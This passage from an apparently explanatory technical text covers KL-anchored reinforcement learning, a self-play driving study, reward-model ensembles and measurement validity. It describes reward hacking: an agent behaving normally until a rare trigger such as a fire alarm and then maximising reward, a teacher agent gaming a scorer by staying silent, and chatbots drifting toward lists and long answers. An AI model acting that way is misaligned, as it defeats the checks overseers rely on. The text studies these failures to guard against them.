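The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters. If the anchor goes left 60% of the time and right 40%, KL(τ‖π) is 1.18 for an agent that goes left 99% of the time and infinite for one that never goes right. In the reverse order, KL(π‖τ) is 0.46 for the first agent and 0.51 for the second. If an agent instead matches the anchor except that 5% of the time it does something the anchor never does, such as climbing over the reception desk, KL(τ‖π) is 0.05 and KL(π‖τ) is infinite. The loss above uses KL(τ‖π),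 which mainly stops an agent from losing human habits. Developers of language models usually use KL(π‖τ), which mainly stops the model from picking up behaviour that humans don't show.

A KL penalty can be read as either a term in a weighted sum or a constraint. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for the language-model form, maximising reward minus a penalty is equivalent to maximising reward under a limit on the divergence. The equivalence depends on being able to mix policies freely, so the two rules can lead to different choices when there are only three finished walkers to choose from.

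### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) tried this on simulated cars in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, with an anchor cloned from 30 minutes of human driving. Training for 140 million steps took five days. Cornelisse, Vinitsky and others tried it again with a much faster simulator in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained each agent for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

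The method is *self-play*, in which copies of the same policy control every road user in a scene. An agent gets 1 for reaching its destination, loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and gets 0 otherwise. The reward has no term for keeping a distance or giving way. Copies that learn together can settle on conventions that work among themselves but not with people, and the anchor is meant to prevent this.

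The researchers cloned the anchor from 200 nine-second recordings of experts driving Waymo's cars. By itself, the anchor reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of test scenes. The agent trained with it, using λ = 0.075, did so in 97%.

In the main test, each policy drove one car through 10,000 new scenes while all other road users followed their recorded movements. The researchers counted a collision as the policy's fault if its car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it.

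| Agent | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Completed without incident | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | None | 2.1% | 97% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 97% | 0.725 |
| Imitation model (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 65% | 0.755 |

The anchor cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds without reducing completion. It also made the remaining collisions milder. Only 2% of collisions with an anchor changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% without one. Much of the change was that agents slowed down, taking an average of 64 steps to reach their destinations instead of 38. However, the car left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%.

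The two measures rank the agents differently. The anchored agent has the fewest at-fault collisions, but the imitation model has the best realism score. Which agent is better depends on whether a team wants to use it as a driver or as traffic for testing a driver.

More human data hardly helped. The at-fault rate was 0.6% with three hours of data and 0.8% with 30 hours, and the realism score did not improve. Ten minutes of data was too little, because although the at-fault rate fell to 1.4%, the rate of all collisions rose from 2.7% without an anchor to 3.9%.

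The study's main weakness is that replayed road users don't react, so the car behind may drive into an agent that waits. Counting only at-fault collisions deals with that case, but an agent can also adapt to partners who never respond. Agents trained directly against replays had at-fault rates of 0.2 to 0.3% in the replay test, but 0.8 to 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. The anchored agent did not train against replays, so its 0.7% is better evidence of coordination, but it never drove with people who could respond to it, and the study included no road tests.

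Its lead over the imitation model also nearly disappears in difficult traffic. In the 200 scenes where the recorded paths crossed most often, the at-fault rate was 2.6% for the agent with 30 minutes of human data, 2.7% for the imitation model and 4.9% for self-play without an anchor. The researchers write that their agents keep the same margins over both alternatives in these scenes, but their figures support this only for the comparison with unanchored self-play.

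### Does staying close to an imitator keep an agent human?

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, object that an anchor cloned from people is only a model of them. An agent can be close to the model, and the model close to the people, while the agent is far from the people. Suppose visitors never vault the reception desk, but the clone allows for the possibility and gives vaulting a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the clone exactly has zero divergence from it. The visitors' divergence from the clone is also tiny, at 0.01. But the agent's divergence from the visitors, KL(π‖τ) with the visitors as τ, is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something they never do.

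Reinforcement learning can amplify even one per cent. Under the language-model form of the penalty, the best policy multiplies the anchor's probability for each action by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reward overrates vaulting by 1, the error multiplies the odds of vaulting by about 2.7 when λ is 1 and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised predictor that assigns weight to every computable explanation of the recordings, with more weight on shorter ones. For the office walker, one explanation is "people walk like this". Another is "people walk like this until the first fire alarm, and then do whatever earns the most reward". If no alarm sounded during the recordings, both fit equally well. The second gets less weight because it is longer, but each extra bit only halves its weight. If it is 20 bits longer, it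 still has about a millionth of the first's weight.

An agent can then behave normally until the alarm and maximise its reward from then on, with a total divergence of at most about 14 (20 × log 2), however long it continues. More recordings would help if they included a fire alarm, but some other simple event would still be missing from them. Cohen and colleagues prove that the simplest such event becomes more complicated extremely slowly as the data grows.

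They also ran an experiment in which a language model, Mixtral, played a student, and an agent playing the teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited how far the agent could diverge from the anchor, which was also Mixtral, over the whole conversation. With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. With a limit of 10, the agent was silent part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's teaching to the trained agents' in 89% and 85% of cases.

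A limit of 10 lets an agent always do something that the anchor does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers keep silent like this even once in 22,000 conversations, so the agent had probably moved further from people than from the model of them. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over a run, because averaging it per word makes a single decisive switch look negligible.

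The theorem proves that a bad policy exists within the limit, but not that training will find it. It also applies to an ideal predictor that no one can build. The researchers acknowledge that present systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. Still, the experiment makes the mechanism plausible, because training produced a policy that exploited a simple, inhuman habit.

The driving results don't refute the objection. The experiments used the other form of the penalty, which gives even less protection against actions that people never take. They also rewarded arriving safely, which is close to what anyone would want from a car, so maximising the reward did little harm. The objection matters more when the reward is a doubtful proxy, such as a trained judge's verdict.

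Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an anchor that follows the rule "Don't do anything I *mightn't* do". It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns. If one plausible model says that visitors never vault the desk, the anchor's probability is zero, and the agent can't vault it without an infinite penalty. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the remainder to ask a person for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the agent's divergence from the person is no greater than its divergence from the anchor. But computing such an anchor for a large network is an open problem, and stopping to ask for help would be strange behaviour for a game character.

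Pessimism can also apply to the reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses the worst-score rule as a training objective. The agent maximises what it would earn under the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy in the situations a base policy meets. The designer still has to guess that correlation, but the guarantee is stronger than the one from Laidlaw and colleagues. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.7 and a divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of 0.7 instead of 0.41.

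### Several judges of the same thing

The four rules involve value judgements because motion, completion and fit are different things. By contrast, merging an *ensemble*, a group of models (say, five reward models) all meant to predict the same human preferences, is mostly a way to reduce error.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found that an ensemble almost always did better than one reward model. When the ensemble chose the best of many answers, using the lowest score any model gave each answer, or penalising disagreement between models, prevented any visible overoptimisation. Averaging the scores still led to overoptimisation when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation.

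Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preference data and found less optimistic results. Their ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it, because the members made the same mistakes. A chatbot trained against one ensemble gave about half its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data. Training against another ensemble doubled the length of summaries. Every member of each ensemble gave these habits high scores, so neither averaging the scores nor taking the minimum could have prevented them. Ensembles did better when their members already differed in the initial training on general text, rather than only in the final stage.

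More recent work explains how much shared errors cost. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the error variance of an average of J judges, where each has error variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ:

variance = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five judges cuts the variance to 0.6σ², and no number of them can bring it below 0.5σ², which two independent judges would achieve. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 1,000 walkers, five independent judges would raise the winner's expected human-likeness from 2.3 to 3.0, but five with correlated errors would raise it only to 2.6. Afrin and Shihab measured real reward models and found that four of them were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

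Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a matching result. If the members' errors average to zero, a large enough ensemble performs as well as the true reward, but adding members does not remove errors that they all share.

The newest comparison gives little support to the worst-score rule. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems, whose answers could be checked exactly. Ranking answers by their average score selected a correct one 10.0% of the time, and ranking them by their worst score did so 10.8% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the more elaborate rules clearly beat the average. The ensemble did beat single models, by about 3 percentage points. The comparison is weak evidence, because the small language model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so there were few correct ones to select.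 Eisenstein and colleagues had also found that differences between rules were usually small.

### Checking with a measure that stayed out of training

When judges share an error, they agree with one another, so looking for disagreement between them won't reveal it. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can separate a shared error from real quality. A team therefore needs a *held-out measure*, which it keeps out of both training and selection and uses only to check the result. Gul and colleagues used three detectors this way on their simulated users.

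A held-out measure is useful only if its errors differ from those of the training reward. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their results with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with a separate language model that was not. The language model revealed more overoptimisation. The same problem would arise if a team trained walkers against one panel's verdicts and tested them with a new classifier trained on those verdicts.

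The held-out measure has its own errors, which can look exactly like an error that all the judges share. A team can tell these errors apart by using two held-out measures with unrelated errors, but a suitable pair is hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families, and the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions. On the open-ended questions, which are much closer to human-likeness than maths problems are, a team could have reported success or failure depending on which model it used.

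### When do different methods measure the same trait?

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a test for whether measures agree because they capture the same trait or because they work in the same way. The researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and calculates the correlation between every pair of results. This is the *multitrait-multimethod* test. Two methods should agree strongly about the same trait, and more strongly than either of these:

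- measures of different traits by different methods;
- measures of different traits by the same method.

Suppose a team has judges rate many walkers on smoothness and route choice, and also computes both from recorded paths. If the judges' smoothness ratings correlate at 0.6 with the computed smoothness but at 0.8 with their own route ratings, both ratings probably reflect a general impression of the walker. Adding them would then count that impression twice.

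*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applied a version of this test to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. Benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models alike, and sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. The effect was largest for benchmarks that a language model scores. One well-known test of social bias agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, perhaps because its questions require careful reading. For human-likeness, agreement between two language-model judges is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between a language model and a panel of people.

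In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) also applied the test to simulated users. They measured six personality traits, such as assertiveness and curiosity, in characters played by language models. Each character filled in a questionnaire about itself, chose what to do in 30 scenarios, and wrote free answers that another language model rated. The methods agreed more about the same trait than about different traits in 63 to 75% of comparisons, depending on the source of the characters. If each comparison is between two correlations, methods that couldn't tell the traits apart would reach about 50%, so these methods do distinguish the traits, but far from completely.

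For 75 of the characters, who were public figures or fictional, the researchers could also use personality ratings from an online community. Across the six traits, the questionnaire's average correlation was 0.80 with the scenario choices and 0.71 with the free answers. Its correlation with the community's ratings was 0.62, and those of the other two methods were 0.57 and 0.52. The methods therefore agreed more with one another than with people's view of the character. Part of the gap could exist because the ratings covered broader traits than the six in the test. But the same model produced all three sets of answers, so a habit of that model could also make them agree without making the character any more like the person.
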